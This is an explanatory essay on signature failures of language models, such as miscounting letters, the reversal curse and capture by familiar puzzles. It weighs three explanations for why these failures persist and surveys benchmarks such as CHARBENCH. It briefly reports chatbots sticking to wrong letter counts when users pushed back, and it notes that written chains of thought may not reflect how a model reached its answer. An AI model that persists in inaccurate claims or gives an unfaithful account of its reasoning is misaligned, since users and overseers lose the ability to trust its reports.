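# Which inhuman failures of language models persist with scale and reasoning training

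## Which failures are called inhuman, and what it means for one to persist

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces new text one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Most of their errors are ones that students also make, such as a wrong date, a slip in a long sum, or a bad guess stated with confidence. A smaller number look odd. These are signature failures, errors typical of language models that a competent person would rarely make on the same question.

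A clear case comes from January 2026. On 4 January, GPT-5.2 Pro, then OpenAI's most capable model, produced a proof for a tightened version of Erdős problem 728. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's verdict that ChatGPT solved it "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback. Later that month, *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reported that GPT-5.2 answered "odd" when asked whether the string 11000 has an even or odd number of 1s. The string has two 1s, so the correct answer is "even".

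The proof came from Pro, the stronger version of the model, while Sato tested the ordinary version and told it to give only its answer, with no tools and no working. Such proofs are also rarer than the headlines suggest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdos problem* cites a database in which one to two percent of attempts on Erdős problems succeed. Even so, no mathematician capable of the proof would miscount the 1s in 11000, even without scratch paper.

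### How a model arrives at an answer

Software cuts text into tokens, pieces that are often several letters long, and a language model receives each token as a unit rather than as separate letters. For example, "strawberry" can become "st", "raw" and "berry" (Yank-Jacobs, 2026, *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*). A short common word needs only one token. In PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'*, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial says that a model has one encoding for "the" and does not get T, H and E.

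The basic training task is next-token prediction, guessing the next token from those before it. After "The capital of France is", the model gives a probability to every token it could produce, and training adjusts the network to give "Paris" a higher probability. Most of the model's grammar, facts and habits come from repeating this over an enormous amount of text.

The network produces each token in a single pass, running the input through its layers once, and the token then joins the input for the next pass. Sato uses the example of 28 × 43, which equals 1204. If each digit is a token, the first pass has to produce the 1 before any other digit of the answer exists, so any calculation the 1 depends on must fit inside that pass.

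A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. For the same product, it might write that 28 × 40 is 1,120 and 28 × 3 is 84, and then add the two. Later passes can use what earlier ones wrote, so the model doesn't have to work out the answer in a single pass. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* dates the technique to 2022, when researchers found that models answered simple logic and math problems better if they were given worked examples or just asked to think step by step.

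Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct final answers reached after a chain of thought. The model makes many attempts at, say, an algebra problem with a known solution, and the training makes the sort of text that led to the right answer more likely. A reasoning model is one that has had this training and writes a chain of thought by default or on request. The line of reasoning models began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. By May 2026, OpenAI (2026) had reported that a general-purpose model of this type disproved Erdős's conjecture on the planar unit distance problem, with a proof that outside mathematicians checked.

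The steps a model writes may not describe how it reached its answer. According to Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. So if an error disappears once a model is allowed to write out steps before answering, researchers still need to find out why.

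### Six signature failures

The following six differ a good deal in how much a person would be puzzled by them. The sample questions are illustrations.

- Letter counting: "How many times does the letter e occur in 'seventeen'?" The answer is four.
- The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer the question whose answer is A. Suppose the only relevant sentence in the training text is "Ilse Brandt is the keeper of the Skarholm lighthouse" (an invented fact). The question is "Who is the keeper of the Skarholm lighthouse?"
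- Latent composition means combining two stored facts in a single pass, with no chain of thought, and models often fail at it. "What is the birth year of the author of *Frankenstein*? Reply with the year only." The model has to get from the book to Mary Shelley, and from her to 1797, without writing her name.
- Probability sensitivity is better performance when the correct answer is likely text or the task is common, with the logic unchanged. "Move each letter of 'tqxxa' back twelve places in the alphabet." The result is "hello". A shift of thirteen places is an old convention on the internet and a shift of twelve is not, so a model may manage the first and fumble the second.
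- Capture by a familiar question: "A man and a goat want to cross a river in a boat that holds them both. How do they do it?" They row across. A captured model reproduces the several crossings of the old puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.
- An adversarial input is text chosen to make a model err, often by an addition that a person would ignore. "Tom has 12 pencils, which he bought in a shop with a green door, and gives away 5. How many has he left?"

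### Three changes that people run together

Newer models may no longer make some error because they are larger, because they were allowed a chain of thought where earlier tests demanded an immediate answer, or because they had reasoning training. Each of these changes can happen without the others, and measuring the effect of each takes a different experiment.

To test the effect of model size, the experimenter compares models of one family on the same questions with the same prompt. Sato did this for multiplication with seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and asked for only the answer. He measured each model's zero-error horizon, which is the largest n for which the model correctly answers every problem of size n or less. The size of a multiplication problem is the larger of its two factors, so a single wrong product of small numbers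 keeps the horizon low.

The smallest model had a horizon of 0, since it gave 1 × 1 as 2, and the largest had a horizon of 42. Accuracy on all products up to 99 × 99 rose from 55.0 to 98.6 percent. The path between was uneven: the 3-billion model scored higher than the 1.5-billion one on accuracy and lower on the horizon (15 against 20). For GPT-5.2 Sato found a horizon of 126 in multiplication and only 4 in parity. Size helps, on this evidence, and still leaves holes in places that nobody would guess from the average. (Scale, the word more common in the literature, covers the size of a model together with the data and computation that went into its training. Even within one family those need not stay fixed.)

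To see what a chain of thought contributes, an experimenter keeps the model the same and changes only whether it may write out its reasoning before answering. A question that spread in early 2026 illustrates half of such a test. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports that a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four said to walk, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

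*The Model Says Walk* (2026) put a version of the question to seven models, followed by the word "Final:", so that they had to answer without working. The score was s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE), the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. Six of the seven models preferred "walk" in all six phrasings, with mean scores from 2.2 to 13.8. A score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive". The scores did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The test did not measure how the same models would answer after working through the question.

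Reasoning training needs a third comparison: one base model before and after the training, with both versions free to write. Outsiders can run it only where a developer releases both. A test of the finished reasoning model alone still shows whether errors remain, and in Sato's trials through the web interface GPT-5.2-Thinking, which writes a chain of thought, often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced. (The paper prints that string inconsistently, so parity is the safer example.)

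Most public claims compare last year's product with this year's instead of making any of these comparisons. The developer has usually changed the model's size, chain of thought and reasoning training together. The training data are also newer, and may contain the question the previous model got wrong, along with its answer. The new product may have tools, and a model that counts letters by running code has not counted them itself. Many products also choose automatically how long to think or which model should reply.

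The standing instructions that a company places before the user's question can determine whether a model answers correctly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the car-wash question 100 times out of 100 when given a short instruction to reason in a fixed structure. With the same instruction inside two longer prompts of the kind a commercial product uses, it passed 0 of 20 times with one and 6 of 20 with the other. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) began with a similar surprise, when an interview-coaching product answered "drive" although every stand-alone model its developers tried answered "walk".

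A user often cannot tell which model replied. In September 2026, a widely shared video showed ChatGPT's voice mode miscounting the e's in "seventeen" as three. It kept to that count even as it spelled the word aloud, and it said it ran on GPT-6. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's reply that the voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand questions to a stronger model but had not done so here. So the video is good evidence about a product that people use, but almost no evidence about GPT-6.

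### Four meanings of "faded"

Suppose the experimenter has settled which model is under test and what it may do. "The failure has faded" can still mean any of four things:

1. The model now answers the famous example.
2. It answers held-out variants, new questions of the same kind that are unlikely to have been in the training data.
3. It answers those variants without a chain of thought.
4. The variants cost it no more effort than comparable questions do, where effort might be the number of tokens in the chain of thought.

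A failure can fade in the first of these senses and persist in all the others. Suppose a model is asked 100 times how many r's are in "strawberry" and immediately answers "three" every time. A newspaper could fairly report that it has learned to count them. The model is then asked to count a chosen letter in each of 200 uncommon words. It gets 164 right when it can write out its reasoning first, but only 70 when it must give just the number. Its chains of thought on these words average 300 tokens, compared with 20 when it is asked which of two words comes first in the dictionary, a task people find about as easy as counting letters.

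Developers have an obvious reason to fix the famous example first. In May 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, counted two p's in "Google". A spokesperson told reporters that the company was working to fix "this particular issue", according to Financial Express' *Why Google’s AI cannot spell ‘Google’*. The remark may have referred to counting within words in general, which the same statement called a known challenge. Outsiders can't tell whether a fix covers one word or the whole ability until someone tries other words. In early June, Yank-Jacobs asked ChatGPT for the n's in the days of the week, and it failed.

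Variants raise another difficulty, because someone has to choose them. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions in which numbers and procedures distract from an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of twelve models avoided the trap in 54.8 percent of them. But in building the set, they kept questions that a strong model had already failed and rewrote those it passed too easily. The result shows that many such questions exist, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading it as a rate for everyday use. The questions also differ from the original car wash question, which is solved by driving, because the right response to them is to refuse the plan.

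### Fundamental failures and the other kinds

Persistence would be less surprising if some failures came from the way these models are built. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) call a failure fundamental when it is usually intrinsic to the architecture and appears across many kinds of task. This category includes the reversal curse, the failure to combine facts, and counting errors.

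An application-specific limitation is a failure in a domain where people expect competence, such as keeping track of what another person believes or planning a robot's movements using only actions that the object permits. A robustness failure occurs when a model scores adequately but its answers are unstable. For example, it may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, then change its answer when someone reorders the options. Researchers look for these failures by altering a question without changing its meaning.

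Song and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, since some fundamental failures show up as robustness problems. Their survey lists irrelevant text in a question both among the cognitive biases, which they count as fundamental, and among the alterations that test robustness. The survey also covers more than signature failures, including anchoring, the pull of an early number on a later estimate, which psychologists first documented in people.

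Calling a failure "fundamental" makes a claim about both its breadth and its cause, and the evidence about cause is stronger for some failures than for others. It is fairly specific for the reversal curse, which the survey attributes to training in one direction, citing work in which BERT, an older model that uses the text on both sides of a gap, did not show the failure. Song and colleagues concede that the root causes of failures to combine facts have not been fully analyzed. They also say that even reasoning models still cannot count robustly, though the ones they name, such as o1 and o3-mini, are well behind those of late 2026.

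They therefore ask for shared collections of failures that keep the historically difficult cases, add newly discovered ones, and are tested on each new generation of models. Such a collection would test the first two meanings of "faded". For the other two, testers would also have to run every question with the chain of thought off, and record its length when it was on.

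## Three explanations of why some failures persist

When a signature failure outlasts larger models and reasoning training, researchers tend to explain it in one of three ways. On the computation view, the failure follows from what a language model computes: it produces probable text, so it slips where the right answer is improbable. On the neglect view, developers could remove the failure and have had no reason to. On the detour view, the weakness is still there in the single pass, and a chain of thought takes the model around it. (These names are only labels. The researchers below don't use them, and some of their findings support more than one view.)

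Which explanation is right matters to anyone who relies on a model. If the computation view is right, next year's model will probably have the same weaknesses, only smaller. If neglect is the cause, a failure can disappear between two releases because a company decided to train on it, while another that nobody looked at stays for years. If a chain of thought avoids a weakness without removing it, the same model may be dependable only when it can write before it answers.

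### Errors as a trace of next-token prediction

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2024) makes the fullest case for the computation view. Autoregression is the technical name for next-token prediction. Following biology and cognitive science, McCoy and colleagues try to understand a system by finding out what problem it developed to solve, because studying only what it does now can leave its failures hard to explain. For example, biologists trace some back pain to people walking on two legs with a mammalian body that evolved for four.

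McCoy and colleagues describe the problem using three factors that the psychologist John Anderson proposed for cognitive systems: the goal, the environment in which the system pursues it, and the limits on what the system can compute. For a language model, these are next-token prediction, text from the internet, and the operations available in a neural network. They leave out the later training that fits a model to human preferences, because next-token prediction took up far more of the training process. That was reasonable for the models they tested, but it is a bigger omission now that reasoning training is a major stage.

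The next step is the one that needs an argument. A text predictor will obviously do better on probable text when its task is to predict text. McCoy and colleagues claim more, that probability will also affect tasks with exactly one right answer, where it ought to make no difference. Take a message in which somebody has shifted every letter by a fixed number of places. To decode it, a model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and by Bayes' rule that is the output with the largest value of

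P(input | output) × P(output).

The left-hand factor, the likelihood, is the probability of seeing this coded text if the output is the message. The right-hand factor, the prior, is how probable the message is as a piece of writing, regardless of the code. Only one message fits the code, so the likelihood should be zero for every other candidate, in which case the prior can't change the result. But neural networks rarely give a probability of exactly zero, so wrong messages keep a small likelihood, and among them the prior is higher for those that read like ordinary text.

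Suppose, with invented numbers, that the message is "It is only a matter of lime", and the model gives the code a likelihood of 0.9 under that reading. Under the reading "It is only a matter of time", the likelihood should be zero, but the model gives it 0.01. If the sentence about time is a thousand times more probable as English, the model favors the wrong reading by about eleven to one. A better model might reduce the 0.01 to 0.0001 and so favor the right reading by nine to one. But the bias remains, and if the correct sentence were another hundred times less probable as English, the better model would get it wrong too.

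McCoy and colleagues draw three predictions from this analysis. Accuracy should be higher when the correct output is probable text. It should also be higher on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, because a model trained on few examples of a task estimates the likelihood badly. Finally, it should sometimes be higher when the input is probable text, but this effect should be weaker. Networks can usually handle new inputs of a familiar kind, except on tasks that depend on having seen the specific input in training, such as giving a named person's birthday.

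The preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), already contained the claim about outputs and ranked it above the claim about inputs, a year before o1. The tests on five models in the *PNAS* article largely agree with the preprint. McCoy and colleagues predict only that one thing is harder for a model than another. They never claim that a model can't do a task at all, so a model that decodes one unusual text correctly is not a counterexample.

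Subbarao Kambhampati reached a related view through his work on reasoning models. In July 2026, he told Quanta Magazine his working hypothesis that such a model performs "approximate retrieval" over its training text, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He doubts that a model writes out its real procedure before giving a solution, because a system trained this way would find describing the steps much harder than guessing the solution. He thinks a chain of thought adds words to the model's context that make a good answer more likely to come next. He compares this to a person mumbling to jog their memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

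The hypothesis may also explain the rapid progress in mathematics and programming. Programs and proofs can be checked, so developers can keep producing labeled examples of successful steps. A model can combine what it learns from them into a plausible result without learning the general method. Kambhampati thinks that most of the time models "probably are not learning the algorithm". He expects each model to have a limit on how far it can follow steps, which he calls its inference horizon. Newer models seem to have longer horizons, though the gains are uneven.

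An outsider can test the probability version more easily than the retrieval version. Researchers can estimate the probability of a sentence with a separate model, as McCoy and colleagues did with the much older GPT-2. Approximate retrieval depends on how close a question is to something in the training text, which the companies keep secret. Until somebody defines "close", researchers can explain a success by saying the question was close enough to the training text, and a failure by saying it was too far away.

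The computation view fits some of the six signature failures better than others. It fits probability sensitivity best. It also fits capture by a familiar question well, since the old river puzzle is far more common in print than any altered version. The reversal curse fits a broader form of the argument, in which a model that learned only to guess what comes next had no direct pressure to learn what came before. Latent composition and irrelevant additions are harder to fit. McCoy and colleagues connect sensitivity to wording and limited compositionality with the training problem, but we cannot predict how often such errors should occur from the probability of the answer alone.

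A determined defender can make the view fit almost any result. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of o1 and found that it did much better than its predecessors but was still sensitive to probability. They thought the gains were to be expected because OpenAI had optimized o1 for reasoning, and that the remaining sensitivity was to be expected because o1 had probably also had a great deal of next-token training. Both explanations are sensible, but together they leave it unclear which result would have counted against the view.

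The *PNAS* article is similarly hard to refute. It treats models' good performance on these tasks when they can run code as evidence for its claim, because code should succeed on them and next-token prediction should fail. It also holds that a single setting with the predicted gap supports the claim, even if the model gets everything right in other settings. By that standard, only a model with no gap in any setting would refute it.

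The argument is still credible because some of its predictions could have proved wrong when they were published. For example, inputs could have turned out to matter more than outputs. To make sure the view could also fail a test on a current model, a researcher can choose the tasks, measure the probability of the answers, and state the smallest gap that would count as support before querying the model.

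A probability gap in a 2026 model would be good evidence that statistics still influence its answers, but weaker evidence that next-token prediction in particular is the cause. McCoy and colleagues grant that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably be sensitive to how common a task is. They also note that people show some of the same effects, though they suspect the effects are weaker in people.

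### Failures that nobody has trained away

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the most direct case for neglect at a gathering of company founders and researchers in San Francisco, which Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates to 20 April. The edited transcript appears in Karpathy (2026), *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*. He asks how a leading model can rework a program of 100,000 lines and still tell him to walk to the car wash. (According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a commentator's write-up of the talk, the model he named was Claude Opus 4.7.)

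Karpathy's answer is "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care.'" Developers train models in environments where software can mark the answers, so models improve fastest on tasks that can be marked this way. Developers also choose which environments to build, and they build more of them for skills that are worth money. Karpathy thinks many tasks that software could mark never made it into training because nobody would pay for the skill.

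Karpathy uses chess to show how a lab's attention to one subject can make a model better at it. He attributes the jump in playing strength from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to a large amount of chess data that somebody at OpenAI decided to add to the training text, though many people took it as a sign of general progress. If he is right, the model would have been weak at chess without that data. He says users are "slightly at the mercy" of whatever labs put into the training data, and have to find out by trial where a model is strong.

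Letter counting is almost a pure case for this argument. A single line of code can produce as many questions as anyone wants and mark the answers, so a lack of verifiability can't have held models back. The only remaining factor is whether developers cared. Karpathy says the "strawberry" question "has now been patched", which is what one would expect on the neglect view once a failure becomes embarrassing. The car wash question would then be next. He goes further about the bloated and awkward code that models write, saying that he sees nothing fundamental preventing a fix and that "the labs just haven't done it yet."

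Karpathy accepts that training on text shapes a model. In the same talk he calls models "statistical simulation circuits", with reinforcement learning added on top of the original training, and McCoy could say much the same. They disagree about what it would take to change the resulting model. Karpathy thinks a weak spot is an area that training hasn't covered yet.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, made a version of this argument to Quanta Magazine. He was responding to a 2025 paper in which Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on some surprisingly simple problems. Bubeck called the results wrong and blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said the problem no longer occurs from GPT-5.5 onward.

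Bubeck's reply is about Apple's puzzles and doesn't directly address letter counting or the reversal curse. He doesn't explain in the quoted remarks what the quirk was, and he works for the company whose models are in question. (Apple declined to make its researchers available.) But his general point is serious. A failure that looks like a limit of the whole method may come from how one generation of models was trained, and a critic who tests only that generation can't tell the difference. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest products. Bubeck also named a model, GPT-5.5, so others can run the old test on it and its successors.

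*LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) makes the most careful case against the idea that such failures are inevitable. It examines three popular explanations of why models miscount letters. Tokens may hide the letters from the model. The model may have seen too little text that deals with single characters. Or its embedding, the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network, may be too small for words with many different letters. Xu and Ma point out that all three explanations put the fault in the model's design or original training, which would mean that users could do nothing about it.

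Their experiments led them to reject all three, and when they had GPT-4o reason before answering, it came close to a perfect score. They conclude that models already have the knowledge and skills for counting and need guidance to use them. (Their test of the token explanation is less decisive than they suggest. It splits words into letters only when the question arrives, in models that learned from ordinary tokens, so it can't show what training on letters from the beginning would have done.)

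Xu and Ma's findings only partly support the neglect view. They argue that the failure isn't inevitable, but they reject the simplest version of the view, that developers gave models too little practice with letters. They also found that extra training on one counting task hardly improved performance on others, which is evidence against the idea that a little attention from developers would fix the problem. They say models lack the habit of reasoning before responding, and they expected future models to improve as developers trained it. If that habit is what developers neglected, reasoning training has been supplying it since late 2024, so the failures that persist in reasoning models need another explanation.

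The neglect explanation also risks being circular. If the only evidence that developers neglected a failure is that it persists, no result can count against the explanation. Its defenders need an independent record of the attention developers gave the failure, made before the test. This could be a benchmark that the developer reports with each release, a description of training data for the task, or a public promise to fix the failure. If a failure received that kind of attention and still appeared on held-out variants, that would be evidence against neglect. So would a failure that disappeared although nobody had worked on it, since general improvement must then have removed it.

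Letter counting comes close to meeting the first condition. It had been a notorious failure since 2024, and Google's AI Overviews still got it wrong in May 2026, even though the company called it a known challenge. But a company can know about a problem without training on it, and nobody outside Google can say how much it had trained its models on letter counting. The neglect view will be hard to test as long as companies keep their training mixtures private.

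### A weakness that a chain of thought goes around

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, summarized for Quanta Magazine what researchers know about AI reasoning. She said that models are more accurate on reasoning tasks when they use a chain of thought, but that the text they write isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside them. She also said that much of the text isn't useful, since it can be removed.

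Mitchell's points raise the question of whether the old weakness remains in the single pass, though she doesn't claim that it does. If the written steps aren't a record of how the model reached its answer, we can't conclude from a correct answer that the model has acquired the ability those steps describe.

The detour view leads to a possible answer, inferred from how these models work. Reasoning training rewards answers that a model reaches after writing, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the model can reach the same answer without the text. The training adjusts the same network used in a single pass, so single-pass ability might improve as a side effect. But it might just as well stay the same while accuracy with a chain of thought climbs to 100 percent.

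None of the researchers in the essay states this argument in full, and those who come closest in print were mainly arguing something else. Xu and Ma noticed that some models scored much better when they could answer freely than when they had to reply with a bare number, and attributed the difference to the models' reasoning before giving the number. McCoy and colleagues suggest that people apply one procedure evenly to common and rare cases by using working memory and explicit reasoning, which may be less available to language models. A chain of thought looks like a substitute for both.

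Writing out intermediate steps might help a model in two ways. The steps might record partial results that the answer depends on, such as 1,120 and 84 when computing 28 × 43. In that case, a wrong partial result would make the product wrong too. Or the extra tokens might help regardless of their content, because they allow more processing before the answer.

Some of the results that Quanta Magazine collects support the explanation that a chain of thought helps by giving a model room to compute. William Merrill and colleagues showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Kambhampati's laboratory found further support when it replaced a model's correct steps. It also found that a model trained only on correct steps still occasionally wrote an invalid derivation, even when its solution was right. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and at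 Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning even encourages models to write faithful chains.

Other results are consistent with models using their written reasoning as notes. Weiyan Shi and colleagues found in 2025 that between 30 and 60 percent of the steps in open reasoning models had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, so the other 40 to 70 percent had some effect. Models probably write both kinds of step, in proportions that depend on the task. Notes seem likely to help with counting letters, because a model that has spelled out a word can refer back to the letters.

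A chain of thought is itself a series of single passes, so the original weakness can return. McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways probability might affect o1's hidden reasoning. Like other language models, o1 could favour probable wording as it writes each step. If its task amounts to choosing among several lines of reasoning, it could also favour the one that ends in a more plausible answer. Both suggestions are speculation, because OpenAI showed users the number of tokens in the reasoning but not its content.

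OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. Outsiders can often measure how long a detour in the reasoning was, but they can't read its steps. For the planar unit distance proof of May 2026, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models.

The hardest question for the detour view is why a reliable detour shouldn't count as a repair. If a model counts the letters in every word correctly whenever it is allowed to write out the steps, it is fair to ask what failure has persisted. People do long division on paper, and nobody says they can't divide. They also count the letters in a long word one at a time. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it]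 reasoning or not". Bubeck finds it more productive to ask what models can do than to discount what they did because of how they did it.

Some failures persist partly for practical reasons. Working through intermediate steps takes time and tokens, and a model can't always do it. Sato's instruction to give only the answer prevented GPT-5.2 from doing so, and a voice assistant that replies at once may not have time to. A model may also skip steps it needs when a question looks easy.

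Mitchell adds a reason about trust. Where an answer is hard to check, she wants a model to be right for the right reason. She grants that scientists use AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, even though nobody knows what associations it relies on.

These replies work only where the model cannot write out intermediate steps, needs many tokens to do so, or does so unreliably. If a model writes a few tokens and is always correct, knowing that the weakness persists does not help a user predict its answers. The claim is still about the inside of the network, and a researcher can test it by switching off the chain of thought. A developer could also try to remove the weakness by training the model to give immediately the answers it previously reached in writing. The weakness would be gone if the model's single-pass accuracy then rose on words outside the training set.

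### Results that would separate the three views

Better scores on the next model will do very little to decide between the three views, because all three are consistent with improvement. It is more useful to look at how the model improved. To test the computation view, researchers can check whether accuracy still falls as the correct answer becomes less probable. For the neglect view, they can check whether the gains came in the tasks that developers had worked on. For the detour view, they can compare answers given with and without a chain of thought.

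A good way to test the neglect explanation is to train a model to count the letter r in a few thousand words, then ask it about other letters, words and alphabets. If the failure was only a gap in training, varied practice should fix it for the new questions too. If the model has collected examples without learning the procedure, its accuracy should fall as the questions become less like those it practised on. On the detour view, any success with new questions may also depend on the model writing out its work. Xu and Ma's result with extra training fits the neglect explanation poorly, although a modest experiment on an open model is weak evidence of what a large company could do.

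The number of tokens a model uses on rare tasks helps distinguish the computation view from the detour view. On either view, a model may need a longer chain of thought for some questions than for others. The computation view predicts that an unusual version of a task should take more tokens than the usual version, even if both need the same number of steps and the model gets both right. On the detour view, length should depend on how much of the work doesn't fit into a single pass, so a rare task should take no more tokens than a common one with as many steps. Testing this requires pairs of questions that differ only in how common they are, such as shifting letters by twelve places in the alphabet and by the more common thirteen.

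Internal representations are the patterns of numbers that form in a network's layers as it processes text. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read a particular fact from these patterns, such as which letters a token contains. They can also alter a pattern and see whether the answer changes. They need this second test because information can be present in a network without affecting its answer. McCoy and colleagues gave models a spelling test instead of examining their internal representations, and concluded that the models robustly encode how their tokens are spelled. So at least for the models they tested, not knowing the spelling is a poor explanation of miscounting letters. Researchers still don't know how the models process this spelling information between reading the question and answering it.

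Only the table's predictions about accuracy on probable and improbable text were published before the first reasoning model. Most of the others are inferences from the arguments above, and people who hold these views might not accept every one. Each view can also be right about a different failure.

| Test | Computation view | Neglect view | Detour view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Fewer errors, but accuracy still falls as the correct answer gets less probable | Little change from size alone; sharp gains where the new training covered the task | Some gain, because more work fits into a single pass; longer items still fail |
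| Chain of thought | Higher accuracy, with the same lean toward probable answers | Large gains where developers trained the model to reason about such tasks | Most errors disappear with it on and return with it off |
| Transfer of a narrow fix to held-out variants | Good on close neighbours of the trained examples, worse on rare variants | Good, provided the training examples were varied | Good if the model can write out a procedure, poor if it must answer at once |
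| Extra effort on rare cases | Longer chains of thought for rare tasks and improbable answers, even at equal accuracy | Extra effort only until the task has had its share of training | Length follows the number of steps, whether the task is rare or common |
| Internal representations | A probable wrong answer competes with the correct one | No working procedure before targeted training, and one afterwards | The ingredients are present, but the answer forms only as the model writes |

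## Counting letters, the failure most often said to be solved

In 2024, it became a standing joke that even the largest chatbot models kept saying "strawberry" has two r's. Most models now answer "three", and Karpathy considers the question patched. These models may have learned to count letters, or they may have learned this particular answer from their training text. To find out which, several groups of researchers have run large-scale tests with other words.

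### What the model has to do

When software splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", the model receives three units instead of the individual letters. To count the r's in a single pass, it must have learned that "st" contains none, "raw" contains one and "berry" contains two, and it must recall all three facts and add them: 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. A person can look at the word and count, but the model is more like someone who sees photographs of three objects and has to say how many r's their names contain.

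The pieces vary from model to model. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives "st", "raw" and "berry" as the typical division. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) says that GPT-4 receives "str", "aw" and "berry", so the r's add up as 1 + 0 + 2. The pieces also change when the word is capitalized or follows a space or bracket. The sixteen variants that Rabe and colleagues list use 22 different tokens, and a model has to learn which letters each token contains.

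Once the model has spelled the word out as "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", every later pass receives the letters separately. The model can then go down the list keeping a running count, without having to recall which letters are in "berry" as it adds. This makes the task easier, but a model can still get it wrong. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* prints a reply in which an ordinary model spelled the word correctly, reported seeing one R, and concluded that there were two.

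### Scores on ordinary words

In *CHARBENCH*, the largest test of this kind, Uzan and Pinter (2026) sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a collection of text, balanced by length. They asked four kinds of question: how often a given letter occurs, how many different letters there are, and where a given letter first and last appears. A one-line program can check the answers. They told the models to reply with only the final number, so the models had no chance to spell the word first.

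| Model | Count a given letter (% correct) | Count different letters | Find first position | Find last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.2 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.1 | 52.1 | 29.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 38.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.7 | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.9 | 43.1 | 34.1 | 20.7 |

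All seven models date from 2024 or earlier and none is a reasoning model, so these results are a baseline for later models. GPT-4o got about one in ten of the letter counts wrong and more than a third of the letter positions. Questions like the "strawberry" one were the easiest of the four types for every model. That makes sense if a model encodes which letters a token contains fairly accurately, but their order much less accurately.

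Larger models weren't consistently better at counting letters. Mistral-7B beat Llama-3.3-70B by ten points with a tenth of the parameters, and GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in the table, beat DeepSeek-V3. Uzan and Pinter also found almost no overlap between the counting questions that different models got wrong, so developers have no common list of difficult words to add to the training data.

The scores in the first column probably overstate how well the models count. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answered "one" could score quite well. Uzan and Pinter report that the models tended to undercount, and that most of them made errors more often as the true count rose.

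Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, removed this advantage by using equal numbers of questions whose answers were one, two and three, so that guessing would be right a third of the time. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they tested, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, did little better. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was. Versions further trained to follow instructions reached about 40 percent, mainly by alternating between "1" and "2". The table covers different models, but Mistral-7B is similar in size, and much of its 71.7 percent may come from the same habit.

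### "Strawberry" and "blueberry"

In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, users found that ChatGPT counted three b's in "blueberry" and kept to that number when they argued with it. One user wrote the word in several ways, including with the letters spaced apart, and still got three. ChatGPT was choosing automatically between a reasoning model and a faster one, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that this mechanism had been broken at the time. The users' posts therefore don't show which model failed.

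A programmer then put both questions to about ten models with no added instructions. He asked each model 100 times how often r appears in "strawberry". Every model was always right except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes answered two or four. He then asked 274 times how often b appears in "blueberry". Most models were again always right, but GPT-5 Chat, the version of GPT-5 made for conversation, often answered three.

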